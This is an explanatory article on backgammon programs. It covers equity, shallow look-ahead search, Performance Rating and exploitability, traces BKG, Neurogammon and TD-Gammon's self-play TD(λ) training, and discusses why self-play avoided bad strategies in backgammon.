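# Backgammon programs: learned evaluation, shallow search and resistance to exploitation

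## Backgammon, equity and what it means to exploit a player

Backgammon is a board game in which two players roll two dice to race their checkers along a track of twenty-four spaces. Since the early 1990s, the strongest programs have judged positions with a small neural network, a mathematical function whose numbers are adjusted by training. They have trained mostly by self-play, in which the program plays both sides and learns from the results. When choosing a move, they look only a turn or two ahead. They overtook the best human players, who then adopted many of their strategies, and nobody has shown a reliable way to beat them by steering the game towards their weak spots. Those weak spots may be too small or too hard to reach, or too few people may have looked hard enough. Telling these explanations apart requires a careful definition of weakness in a game of dice.

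### The rules and the notation

*How to Play*, on the website Backgammon Galore, gives the standard rules. The board has twenty-four narrow triangles called points, a word also used for units of score. Each player numbers the triangles from 1 to 24, starting in their own home board. The players count from opposite ends, so one player's 24-point is the other's 1-point. Each player moves towards their own lower numbers, so the two sides travel in opposite directions. Each side starts with fifteen checkers: two on the 24-point, five on the 13-point, three on the 8-point and five on the 6-point.

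Each die is a separate move, and a player may use both on the same checker or move two different ones. A double gives four moves of the same number. Players must use as much of the roll as they legally can, even when every option weakens their position.

A player holds a point by having two or more checkers on it, and a checker may land on any point the opponent does not hold. A single checker is a blot, and an opposing checker that lands on it hits it and sends it to the bar, the ridge down the middle of the board. The hit checker must re-enter through the opponent's home board before its owner can move any other checker. A run of consecutive held points is a prime. No checker can pass a prime of six points, because no die shows more than six. A player who has fallen far behind may hold two points deep in the opponent's home board and wait there for a late chance to hit. This defence, called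 a back game, produces some of the strangest positions in backgammon.

Once all fifteen of a player's checkers have reached home, the player may start to bear them off, meaning remove them from the board. The first player to remove all fifteen wins. An ordinary win earns one point. The win is a gammon, worth two points, if the loser has borne off no checkers, and a backgammon, worth three, if the loser also still has a checker on the bar or in the winner's home board.

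The doubling cube multiplies these scores. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake. The opponent can refuse and lose the current stake, or accept, play on for twice as much and hold the sole right to make the next double. The stake can be doubled any number of times. In a match, the first player to reach an agreed score wins, while in money play each game is settled separately.

Most writers use the notation from Paul Magriel's 1976 book *Backgammon*, and *An Introduction to Backgammon Notation* (The Gammon Press, 2015) explains it. In this notation, 13/8 means moving a checker from the 13-point to the 8-point. A player who opens with a 4 and a 3 might play 24/21 13/9. An asterisk marks a hit, as in 8/4*. Bar/21 means entering a checker from the bar, and 6/off means bearing one off. A number in brackets shows how many checkers make the same move, so 13/8(2) means moving two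 checkers from the 13-point to the 8-point.

### Equity, and how a program picks a move

The equity of a position is the average number of points a player can expect to win from it, with losses counting as negative. Without the cube, five probabilities are enough to work it out. Strehl (2026), in *PureTD*, a paper on a backgammon network that learned entirely by self-play, gives the usual formula:

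$$E = 2P(\text{win}) - 1 + P(\text{win gammon}) + P(\text{win backgammon}) - P(\text{lose gammon}) - P(\text{lose backgammon})$$

A backgammon counts here as a gammon too, and a gammon as a win, so each term only has to add one extra point.

Strehl reprints a position in which Zdenek Zizka, one of the world's top players, had a double five to play. Running with 23/13(2) wins 70.94% of the time. It wins a gammon or better in 16.23% of games and a backgammon in 0.20%, and it loses a gammon or better in 5.08% and a backgammon in 0.18%. The equity is therefore 1.4188 − 1 + 0.1623 + 0.0020 − 0.0508 − 0.0018, or about +0.531. The attacking play 23/18(2) 6/1*(2) has an equity of +0.428, so running is clearly right without a cube. But Zizka owned the cube at 2, and when the value of a later redouble is included, attacking is worth +0.723 and running only +0.656. Zizka ran, which gave up 0.067 in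 equity even though running was better on every outcome probability. Most programs estimate equity without the cube and then adjust it by formula.

Some positions may have no equity. Analysts have constructed positions in which it seems right for both sides to keep redoubling forever, and the average would then never converge. Strehl notes that nobody has formally proved that this happens.

Picking a move is simple once a program can estimate equity. According to *The depth to search and plies*, a page in the GNU Backgammon manual, this free program lists every legal move for the roll and passes each resulting position to its network. The network returns the chances of winning and losing singly, by a gammon or by a backgammon, and the program uses them to rank the moves. An estimate made this way, without playing on from the position, is called an evaluation. *Temporal Difference Learning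 and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that TD-Gammon, the program that established the method, also scored every legal move and played the one with the highest expected outcome.

### Looking ahead through the dice

An evaluation may be wrong, and a program can check it by looking at what might happen next. Two dice can fall in 36 equally likely ways but make only 21 distinct rolls. The blog post *multiple plies* (2012) gives the weights: 1/36 for each of the six doubles and 1/18 for each of the fifteen mixed rolls. Suppose a move leaves position $x$ with the opponent about to roll. Looking one turn ahead replaces the network's own figure $V_0(x)$ with

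$$V_1(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{21} p_d \, \min_{y \in R(x,d)} V_0(y)$$

where $p_d$ is the probability of roll $d$, $R(x,d)$ is the set of positions the opponent can reach with it, and $V_0(y)$ is the network's estimate of equity for the player who made the first move. The minimum is there because the opponent picks the reply that hurts that player most. A second turn of look-ahead applies the same averaging to each $y$, this time with a maximum, since the first player is choosing again.

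If the network were perfect, $V_0$ and $V_1$ would be equal everywhere and search would change nothing. Search helps where the network's estimate of a position is inconsistent with its estimates one turn later. It helps much less with an error shared by a whole family of positions. If the network overrates $x$ and every position reachable from $x$ by 0.2 points, the average is also 0.2 too high.

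The number of positions to evaluate grows very fast with each turn of look-ahead. Each of the 21 distinct rolls allows about 20 legal moves on average, so looking one turn ahead means evaluating roughly 21 × 20 = 420 positions for each candidate move. Strehl counted an average of 397 over 100,000 self-play games without the cube, and 752 when a turn also includes the decision whether to double. Tesauro put the number at several hundred, compared with 30 to 40 for chess and 8 to 10 for checkers. Looking two turns ahead takes about 160,000 evaluations and three turns about 64 million, which is roughly what a chess program would need to look five turns ahead if it skipped no moves. Tesauro estimated that the full game has more than $10^{20}$ positions, too many to store in a table, so lookup tables are practical only for simplified endings.

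Programs therefore shorten the list of candidate moves. By default, eXtreme Gammon, the commercial program that most serious players use for analysis, runs its two-turn search on at most four moves, all with an equity within 0.08 of the best move's at the previous stage. eXtreme Gammon's *Search Interval* notes that this sometimes eliminates the best move.

Published depths are easy to misread, because programs number their "plies" from different starting points. Counting turns of look-ahead avoids the confusion.

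| Turns of look-ahead | What the program considers after its own move | GNU Backgammon | eXtreme Gammon and Snowie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the resulting position only | 0-ply | 1-ply |
| 1 | the opponent's roll and reply | 1-ply | 2-ply |
| 2 | the opponent's turn, then its own next roll and move | 2-ply | 3-ply |

Snowie, the third program in the table, is an older commercial one.

### Performance Rating

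Dice decide so many individual games that results are a slow way to measure skill. Players use the Performance Rating, or PR, which ignores who won and adds up the equity lost through mistakes:

$$\text{PR} = 500 \times \frac{\text{total equity lost}}{\text{number of unforced decisions}}$$

A lower PR is better. A PR of 1.0 means an average loss of 0.002 points of equity per decision. A player who loses 1.2 points of equity over 200 real decisions in a match has lost an average of 0.006 per decision, for a PR of 3.0.

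The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB) awards lifetime titles on this scale. It uses eXtreme Gammon to analyse live, clocked matches of at least seven points, then averages a player's PR over their most recent matches, going back until the match lengths total 300 points. Madsen (2025), in *Confidence intervals for PR*, explains that the long average matters because some matches pose much harder decisions than others, so a player's PR varies considerably between them. USBGF's *Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB)* lists the thresholds as 2.5 or lower for a Super Grand Master, 4 for a Grand Master and 6.5 for a Master, with certificates at 10 for Advanced players and 16 for Intermediate players. Strehl reports that only two living players hold the highest title, and most people regard a PR below about 2 as superhuman.

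PR measures a player's decisions against the evaluations of another program, eXtreme Gammon. A PR of zero would mean that eXtreme Gammon found no errors. When eXtreme Gammon evaluates a position wrongly, PR penalises players who choose the better play and misses the error of those who make the same mistake as the program.

### Exploitability

PR scores a player's decisions in whatever positions happen to come up. It leaves open what would happen against an opponent who had studied that player and chose the positions accordingly. Game theory has a measure for this. Let $v(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average number of points per game that a player with fixed strategy $\pi$ wins against an opponent with strategy $\sigma$, and let $v^*$ be the fair value of the game, the average result between two perfect players. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

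$$\varepsilon(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi,\sigma)$$

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall in this way for each seat at the table and then average over the seats. In backgammon both sides start with the same set-up and a roll of the dice decides who goes first, so $v^*$ is zero. Exploitability is then just the number of points per game that the best possible opponent would win. (The definition needs equities to exist, so it works cleanly for play without the cube or with a cap on the stakes.)

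Finding that best opponent is easier than solving the game. Once the program's strategy is fixed, its replies become part of the environment, like the dice, so finding a counter-strategy is an ordinary one-player learning task. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters this way. An exploiter that wins gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, but one that fails gives no upper bound, since a better one may exist. Computing exploitability exactly requires a pass through the entire game. Timbers and colleagues call that barely feasible for a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and backgammon has more than a million times as many positions.

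Exploitability is a crude measure in chess. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the opponent can repeat the line every time. In backgammon, the dice prevent anyone from forcing the same sequence twice. An exploiter therefore has to come out ahead on average over many different games, and exploitability is measured in fractions of a point.

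In poker and in rock, paper, scissors, a sound player has to randomise because opponents can exploit predictable play. If a poker player bets only with good cards, for example, opponents soon stop calling. Backgammon players don't need to randomise, because both see the whole board and neither knows the next roll. Every legal move therefore has a definite value against best play, and choosing at random between two moves is never worth more than playing the better one. A perfect player could make the same move in the same position every time, and even publish the full list in advance, without losing anything. Bluffing has no purpose because there is nothing to conceal. Whatever an exploiter wins from a backgammon program has to come from the program's mistakes in moves or cube decisions, and predictability only makes those mistakes easier to find.

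This is also why the programs play the same way against every opponent. In a 2022 forum thread, *I think XG should have a beavering threshold*, a player suggested that eXtreme Gammon should infer something from its opponent's decision to double. Timothy Chow replied that this would violate the philosophy behind such programs. Chow thought a program that adapts to its opponent's failings was possible in principle, but that nobody had enough incentive to write one. Such a program might well win more from weak players, since a strategy that is hard to exploit isn't necessarily good at exploiting others. Timbers and colleagues tested a nearly unexploitable strategy for Leduc poker, a toy version of the game, against a badly flawed learner. The strategy won only 30% of what an opponent tailored to that learner could have won.

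### Superhuman, accurate on average, hard to exploit

The claim that a program is better than any human is based on its results against particular opponents, most of whom were playing their normal game. The claim can be true even if the program has large weaknesses, as long as nobody has found them. Successful poker programs have had such weaknesses. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested leading programs of the day, including the second- and third-place finishers in that year's main computer competition, and found that all of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

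A program is close to perfect on average if it has a very low error rate in the positions that ordinary games produce. There is good evidence that backgammon programs meet this standard. In Strehl's tests, GNU Backgammon, looking two turns ahead, had a PR of 0.51, far below the Super Grand Master line. Such figures usually come from self-play, which might understate a program's error rate by keeping it in familiar positions. Strehl checked for this effect by testing the new network without look-ahead. Its PR was 0.80 against itself and 0.86 against GNU Backgammon, a difference within the margin of error. Neither opponent, however, chose its moves to expose weaknesses in the network.

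Calling a program hard to exploit is a claim about every possible opponent, including one built to exploit it. A low average error does not establish that claim. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one kind of back game, where it loses half a point. If that back game comes up once in a thousand games of normal play, the program loses an average of 0.0005 points per game. With 20 unforced decisions a game, its PR is 0.0125, which any tournament analyst would call flawless.

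Suppose an opponent learns about the flaw and can bring about the back game one time in four by making slightly inferior early moves, which give up 0.05 points per game. The opponent gains 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.075 points per game, which is 150 times the program's ordinary losses and not far below the 0.085 points per game that Strehl's network wins from GNU Backgammon when neither looks ahead. The program plays the same way in both calculations but faces a different mix of positions. The result is just as sensitive to the size of the early concessions. If they exceed 0.125 points per game, the opponent loses more than it gains, and the flaw, though real, can't be exploited profitably this way.

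Real errors cluster like this to some extent. eXtreme Gammon measured how much the first version of its program lost by trimming its list of moves, compared with searching 32 candidates at the same depth. Over 11,406 games of self-play, the loss averaged 0.0034 points per game, and four games in five showed none. The largest loss in a single game was 0.652 points, nearly 200 times the average. That game was an extreme back game lasting 71 moves a side, in which one player at one stage had all fifteen checkers in the opponent's home board, though neither side had been trying to reach that position.

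## TD-Gammon: learning to evaluate positions by self-play, 1991–1998

Before programs learned to evaluate backgammon positions, people wrote the evaluations by hand. The best such program was BKG, which Hans Berliner began in 1974 at Carnegie Mellon University. Berliner had won the world correspondence chess championship and spent six years on a chess program, and he wanted to study evaluation in a game that didn't rely on deep search. Backgammon suited this because the dice make deep search impractical.

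### BKG and the edges between its formulas

BKG chose moves by evaluating positions, without look-ahead. Its evaluation was at first a weighted sum of features. Berliner (1977), in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, attributed most of its strength to two of them, the danger of having a blot hit and how well the player's points blocked the opposing checkers. A constant weight can only reflect a feature's average importance, but a strong home board, for instance, is worth far more when there is a good chance of hitting a blot.

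Berliner therefore sorted positions into classes and gave each class its own formula. BKG played better, but it made mistakes where two classes met, which Berliner called edge effects. *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) gives the example of a roll of 6-5 that Black could play in two ways. Running with both rear checkers would turn the game into a pure race, while moving two other checkers would keep the two sides in contact. BKG could compare two racing plays or two blocking plays, but it had trouble comparing a racing play with a blocking play because their scores came from different formulas. It also got stuck inside a class, because it would take a dangerous turn to reach a better kind of game only when it had no safe alternative.

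Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, traces all this to sudden steps in the evaluation. A program that always picks the highest score will rush to cross a step that raises its score and delay crossing one that lowers it, even when the position barely changes. Its search for the best score therefore leads it to the flaw even if no opponent sets a trap.

The remedy was to let the weights change gradually. The new evaluation had the form

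$$V = A_1F_1 + A_2F_2 + \dots + A_nF_n$$

where each $F_i$ measures some feature of the position and each $A_i$ says how much that feature matters at present. The $A_i$ depend on slowly changing things, such as the stage of the game, so the program slides from one set of priorities to another. The smoother versions scored 66% on a set of textbook problems, compared with 45% for the last version without the change, and took about 62% of the points when the two played each other. They also held 15–20% more backgammon knowledge, which Berliner thought far too little to explain the gain.

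One of these versions, BKG 9.8, played an exhibition match in Monte Carlo on 15 July 1979 against Luigi Villa, who had just won the world title. BKG won 7–1 and took the $5,000 purse. No program had beaten a world champion at a board or card game before.

Berliner did not claim that BKG was the better player. A good intermediate player has perhaps one chance in three of winning a seven-point match against a world-class opponent, and BKG had somewhat better dice. Berliner later gave the program the 80 unforced moves Villa had faced, and it chose Villa's move in 51 of them. In the other 29, Berliner judged one of BKG's choices clearly better than Villa's and seven clearly worse, and left the remaining 21 for stronger players to settle.

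### Neurogammon: learning from an expert's choices

With a neural network, programmers could avoid writing the formulas by hand. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on a large set of positions that a human expert had evaluated. Gerald Tesauro then built Neurogammon at IBM, with six networks for choosing moves at different stages of the game and a seventh for the doubling cube. For training, Tesauro played 400 games against himself, and the networks learned to treat his move in each position as the best one. Their inputs also included hand-made features that represented concepts experts use.

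Neurogammon entered the first Computer Olympiad, in London in 1989. Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon* lists it with five wins in five matches and the runner-up with three. Neurogammon played at the level of a strong intermediate human.

A program that learns from experts also learns their mistakes. Tesauro considered this a serious problem in backgammon, where experts had reversed many near-unanimous opinions over the previous twenty years. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself instead.

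### TD-Gammon's network

The first version of TD-Gammon took only the raw board position as input, without computed features such as the strength of a blockade or the chance of a blot being hit. Its network had 198 inputs, 99 for each side. Four inputs for each of the 24 points described a side's checkers there, distinguishing a blot, a held point and a held point with spare checkers. The side's remaining three inputs covered checkers on the bar, checkers borne off and whose turn it was.

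The inputs fed a layer of 40 hidden units, so called because they sit between the inputs and the outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every input $x_i$ by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The squashing function lets the importance of one feature depend on others. Without it, the whole network would compute only a weighted sum, like BKG's first evaluation.

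Four output units combine the hidden units in the same way. They estimate the probabilities of a single win for White, a gammon for White, a single win for Black and a gammon for Black. Tesauro left out backgammons because they are rare. The four outcomes don't overlap, so White's equity is the sum of their probabilities, weighted by +1, +2, −1 and −2.

A network of this size has 198 × 40 + 40 × 4 = 8,080 weights, not counting any constant terms. These weights contain all of the program's information about backgammon beyond the rules.

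The cube played no part in training. Tesauro added it afterwards, by feeding the network's estimates into a theoretical doubling formula from the 1970s.

### Self-play and the TD(λ) update

Training began with random weights, so the first games were random too. The same network chose the moves for both sides. It always played the move it rated highest, so the variety in its games came from the dice. Early games could last several hundred or even several thousand moves, counting both sides, compared with 50 or 60 when people play.

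The result of such a game gives very little information about which moves were good. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a family of methods named by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, adjusts its estimates before the result is known by comparing each one with the next. If White's estimated chance of winning is 52% now and 60% a move later, the later figure is probably more accurate because it takes one more roll into account, so the method moves the earlier estimate a little towards it.

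TD-Gammon used a version called TD(λ), with λ pronounced "lambda". After each move it changed the weights by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $t$ counts the positions in the game so far, and $w_t$ is the full list of weights at position $t$. $Y_t$ is the network's output for that position, and $Y_{t+1} - Y_t$ is the change from one estimate to the next. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small constant that limits how far the weights move. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the rate at which the estimate for position $k$ would rise as each weight increased. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the latest change in the estimate corrects the estimates of earlier positions. The formula applies to one output, and the program adds up the weight changes from all four.

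Here is one update with invented numbers, for a single weight and the output for a single win by White. Let α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The game has reached its third position, and White's estimated chance has just gone from 0.52 to 0.60. Suppose that raising the weight slightly would have raised the estimate for the second position at a rate of 0.10, and the estimate for the first at a rate of 0.20. Then:

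- The surprise is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08.
- The sum is 1 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, because the older position counts half.
- The weight rises by 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.0016.

With λ = 0, only the latest estimate would count, and the weight would rise by 0.0008. With λ = 1, both estimates would count in full, and it would rise by 0.0024. Each change is tiny, but the program adjusts thousands of weights at once and repeats the process after every move. Small values of λ worked about equally well, and large values worked worse. After 1992 Tesauro set λ to zero, which halved the computation.

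When the game ends, the actual result $z$ replaces the next estimate. If White's last estimated chance of a single win was 0.90 and White wins a single game, the prediction error is +0.10. If Black gets a lucky roll and wins, the error is −0.90. The update doesn't distinguish bad luck from a bad estimate. This is one reason to keep the learning rate α small, since luck averages out only over many games.

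The final result of each game is the only information that reaches the network from outside. Its other training targets are its own later estimates, so knowledge has to spread back from the ends of games towards the beginning. The program also plays both sides of these games. If it misplays some rare kind of position as both attacker and defender, its estimates can match its own results very well and still be wrong about what better players would achieve.

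### What the network learned, and when

Tesauro had expected little from random play and was surprised by how well it worked. Within a few thousand games, the network learned to hit blots, play safe and make new points. It learned subtler ideas after several tens of thousands of games. Larger networks and longer training both helped, and after 200,000 games the network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon, even though it used none of the expert moves or concepts that Neurogammon was built on. The weights between its inputs and hidden units had formed regular patterns across the board, some of which roughly matched features that a human designer might have chosen.

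Tesauro then gave the self-taught network Neurogammon's hand-made features as extra inputs, including the strength of a blockade and of the home board, and the chance of a blot being hit. The resulting program, TD-Gammon 1.0, had 80 hidden units, trained on about 300,000 games, and was much stronger than either of its predecessors. The program that impressed the experts was therefore only partly self-taught, since it learned how much the features mattered but people had chosen them.

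According to Tesauro's summary, Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played TD-Gammon and wrote about it, estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players. He estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points, the best earlier commercial program 0.66, and most commercial programs well over a point. These are one expert's judgements, but the gaps between them are large.

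Version 2.0 added one turn of look-ahead, which Tesauro called a 2-ply search, for moves that looked plausible without it. This version had also trained for longer, about 800,000 games, so it is unclear from its better results against people how much of the gain came from search. The effect of a second turn of look-ahead, added in version 3.0 in 1995, is easier to isolate because that version had trained for the same number of games as version 2.1, 1.5 million. Tesauro put version 3.0's advantage over 2.1 at 0.07 to 0.08 points per game.

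### Matches against experts

TD-Gammon played four substantial series against leading players and narrowly lost each one.

| Version and year | Turns of look-ahead | Opponents | Games | Program's net score | Average per game | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1991 | 0 | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | ±0.82 |
| 2.0, 1992 | 1 | Kent Goulding, Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester and others | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | ±0.95 |
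| 2.1, 1993 | 1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | ±0.93 |
| 3.1, 1998 | 2 | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | ±0.59 |

The 1993 session was even closer than its score suggests. Robertie trailed until he went ahead in the last game. The 1998 match took place over three days at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Version 3.1 had 160 hidden units and had trained on more than 6 million games.

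The margins of error in the last column are wide, so the scores are weak evidence of relative strength. The margins assume that the result of a single game has a standard deviation of three points, which is typical for money play with the cube. The average over $n$ games then has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{n}$, and the margin is about twice that. The 1998 result is consistent with the program being anywhere from half a point per game better than Davis to more than half a point worse. The apparent progress from −0.25 to −0.03 between versions 1.0 and 2.1 is about a third of the standard error of the difference. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 points per game would take about 3,600 games, or more than three months of daily play at the pace of the 1998 match.

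The experts' study of individual moves is better evidence. After the 40-game session, Robertie thought that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players, and he would have made it the favourite in a long session because it never got tired or careless. Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, studied dozens of its games. He checked the difficult moves with rollouts, in which a computer plays a position out many times, and concluded that the program's positional judgement was "far better than mine". TD-Gammon lost the 1998 match to Davis, but rollouts indicated that it moved its checkers considerably better, with errors that lost it 0.050 points per game compared with 0.183 for Davis.

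Players also began to copy some of TD-Gammon's opening moves, an unlikely thing to do with a program they considered weaker than themselves.

### Wrong by a tenth of a point, and right about the move

TD-Gammon played well even though its estimates of equity were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and the difference between the best move and the second best is often much smaller than that. Tesauro explained that a program can choose the right move despite a large absolute error, the distance between an estimate and the true equity, as long as its relative error, the error in the difference between two estimates, is small.

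Suppose three plays have true equities of +0.12, +0.09 and +0.02, and the network rates them at +0.23, +0.19 and +0.13. (The numbers are invented.) Every estimate is at least 0.10 too high, but the order is correct, so the program chooses the best play.

The errors have to be very similar for this to work. If two estimates each have an error with standard deviation $s$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of

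$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If $s$ = 0.1 and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the estimated difference between two plays has an error of about 0.14. When the true difference is 0.03 and the errors are normally distributed, the program picks the worse play 42% of the time. This falls to 25% at ρ = 0.9 and about 2% at ρ = 0.99. A program with errors of a tenth of a point can therefore play at master level only if nearly all of the error is common to the moves it is comparing.

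When a backgammon network compares candidate moves, its errors usually cancel. The moves all start from the same position and shift only a few checkers, so the resulting boards are very similar, and a network that responds smoothly to its inputs will misjudge them by about the same amount. BKG had edge effects because it scored plays on opposite sides of a boundary with different formulas, whose errors were unrelated. A single smooth network has no such boundaries, but it can have a milder version of the problem. If one play starts a race and another keeps the two sides in contact, the resulting positions have less in common and their errors are less likely to cancel.

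An error that is the same for every candidate move cancels when the program compares them, but an error in estimating equity does not cancel when the program decides whether to accept a double. Declining loses one point and accepting doubles the stake, so accepting is right when the equity is above −0.5, if we ignore the value of owning the cube. Suppose the true equity is −0.55 and the network estimates −0.45. The program accepts, and its expected loss is 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 points instead of 1, so it loses the full tenth of a point by which the estimate was wrong.

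### The weaknesses experts saw

Woolsey thought TD-Gammon was best in vague positions, where judgement matters more than calculation, which made it the opposite of the chess computers of the time. Its technique was weaker, and one of Woolsey's examples was bearing in against an anchor, a point that a player holds in the opponent's home board. The opponent has to bring the last checkers home past the anchor without leaving a blot, and the safer of two arrangements may be the one that fewer rolls break up. A person can count those rolls, but TD-Gammon's network could only estimate the risk.

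*the neural net backgammon programs*, an online guide from 2001 that draws on Woolsey's findings, adds races to the list, along with building a home board while holding a defensive point. It suggests that such positions are hard to learn because their values are less smooth, as moving one checker one space can sharply change the number of bad rolls. If so, the smoothness that cured BKG's problems also led to errors in technical positions. These errors were usually small, because the plausible moves in such positions tend to be close in value. Robertie also found only minor errors in the program's endgame play, and Tesauro expected a second turn of look-ahead to remove many of them.

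The evidence on TD-Gammon's cube decisions is mixed. Woolsey found that the program systematically accepted too many doubles in certain types of position because it underestimated its risk of losing a gammon, and its estimates fed directly into the doubling formula. Yet analysts who rolled out the 40 games against Robertie estimated that cube errors lost TD-Gammon only 0.013 points per game, compared with 0.081 for Robertie. The 1998 match shows how both findings could be true. In the sixteenth game TD-Gammon redoubled to 8, a mistake that lost it about 0.9 points of equity and probably the match, although Davis had done nothing special to provoke it.

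Neither Robertie nor Woolsey named back games as a particular weakness. Woolsey rated TD-Gammon above JellyFish, a commercial program that used the same method, in back games and in battles between opposing primes. JellyFish was better at all-out attacks. Each program also tended to choose the kind of game it played best. *the neural net backgammon programs* tentatively suggests that a network that plays one type of position well wins more often from it in self-play, so it rates that type more highly and chooses it more often. A network could also avoid the positions it plays badly and so get less practice in them. Woolsey's comparison doesn't show how well either program played back games in absolute terms. The four series against experts could hardly have settled that, since they totalled 229 games across four versions of TD-Gammon, and few backgammon games turn into back games.

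## First explanations of why self-play worked in backgammon, 1992–1998

An old worry about self-play is that a program that learns only from its own games can settle on a bad strategy and never detect the problem, because its strategy determines which positions it sees. The risk that a network will avoid the positions it plays badly is one form of this worry. In the 1990s, Tesauro, Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair tried to explain why this had caused so little trouble in backgammon.

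### How a bad strategy can look good

Suppose a program has to choose between two moves. The first is worth 0 points and the second +0.3, but the network rates them at +0.1 and −0.2. (The numbers are invented.) The program plays the first move. Training gradually lowers its estimate of that move to 0, which is still higher than −0.2, so the program keeps playing it. Because it doesn't play the better move, its estimate of that move stays too low unless training on other positions raises it. Meanwhile, its estimates for the positions it does reach agree with one another and with the results of its games, so the training data contains no sign of the mistake.

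In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) warned that a network could get stuck in "self-consistent but non-optimal" strategies. He thought the danger was greater while the two sides were still in contact than in a race, where the best move hardly depends on what the opponent does. The network would also train on its own style of play and then face people and programs whose styles led to different positions.

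Existing proofs gave little reason to expect self-play to work in backgammon. Mathematicians had proved that temporal-difference learning finds the right predictions only in simple cases, such as a linear network or a table with an entry for every position, and the proof for a table assumes that the learner visits each position infinitely often. Tesauro's network with 40 hidden units encountered about ten million positions in its 200,000 training games, fewer than one in a trillion of all possible positions. The proofs also covered only prediction, but this network chose the moves as well.

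### The evidence from checkers and Go

In his 1995 article, Tesauro wrote that researchers had found such pathologies in checkers and Go. The two papers he cited are less definite.

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that scored positions with a weighted sum of features and adjusted the weights as it played. Samuel's attempts to make it learn while playing both sides were "relatively unsuccessful", so he divided it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha's weights changed during a game, while Beta's stayed fixed. Beta copied Alpha's weights if Alpha won. After three losses, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, a deliberately drastic change meant to free it from a dead end. Samuel compared learning to a search for the highest peak in a landscape with many lower peaks on which the program could get trapped.

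Samuel also noticed an extreme version of the problem. His program learned by making its score for a position match the score it calculated by looking ahead. If it scored positions by counting the squares on the board, the two scores would always match, because the count never changes, but they would contain no information about checkers. He prevented this by forcing the program to score positions higher when it had more pieces than its opponent. However, he didn't say what had gone wrong when one player learned for both sides, so his paper doesn't show that the program had stayed within a narrow range of positions.

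The Go paper treats the trap as a risk to avoid. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, trained networks on a small 9×9 board. Go has no dice, so a network that always chose its favourite move would play the same game again and again until its weights changed. They therefore made it choose move $m$ with probability

$$P(m) \propto e^{V(m)/T}$$

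where $V(m)$ is the network's estimate of the resulting position and $T$, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. They started with nearly random moves and lowered $T$ as training went on. In theory, they noted, the trap shouldn't exist, because the network playing White would learn to take advantage of Black's habits and so force Black to change them. They randomised the moves because they were worried about what would happen in practice, and they reported no run without this precaution.

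Learning by self-play was slow in Go. A network like Tesauro's needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program. Another network did so in 3,000, so much of the delay came from the first network's design. The second network scanned the whole board for the same local patterns and predicted the fate of every point instead of only the final margin. Training against Wally instead of by self-play gave better results at first. But after about 2,000 games, the network began to specialise in beating Wally and got worse against another program, The Many Faces of Go.

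In *Toward an Ideal Trainer* (1994), which Tesauro recommended on the general problem, Epstein also found that a program directing its own training may overlook important situations. Random choices did not reliably supply the missing variety. Epstein concluded that a learner needs broad experience of play at many levels, which can come from the trainer or from the game itself.

### Tesauro's four explanations

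The dice give backgammon much of its variety. A program with a fixed strategy can face 21⁴ = 194,481 different sequences of rolls over four turns, whereas in a game without chance it would follow a single line of play. Bad rolls also force it into positions it would never choose, so it practises defending them. Tesauro pointed out that researchers working on Go and Othello had found it important to add randomness.

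The dice vary the positions a program faces, but they don't make it try plans it rates poorly. Tesauro's self-taught networks of 1992 tended toward running and tactical exchanges. Networks he had trained on an expert's moves tended toward blocking, which often led to back games and battles between primes that they couldn't evaluate properly. He saw this as a possible advantage of self-play, since a self-taught program at least learns to handle the positions its own strategy leads to. This helps less against an opponent whose strategy leads to different positions.

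Backgammon games also end however badly both sides play, and the network needs finished games because the result is its only outside information. Each side starts a total of 167 spaces from bearing off all its checkers, and an average roll moves them just over 8 spaces, so a player who was never hit would need only a little over 20 turns. Checkers move backwards only when an opponent hits them, and the rolls eventually bring them all home. In a game without dice, two untrained players could repeat a cycle of moves forever unless the rules forbade it, and the network would never receive a result. Samuel had to stop his games of checkers after 70 moves and judge who was ahead.

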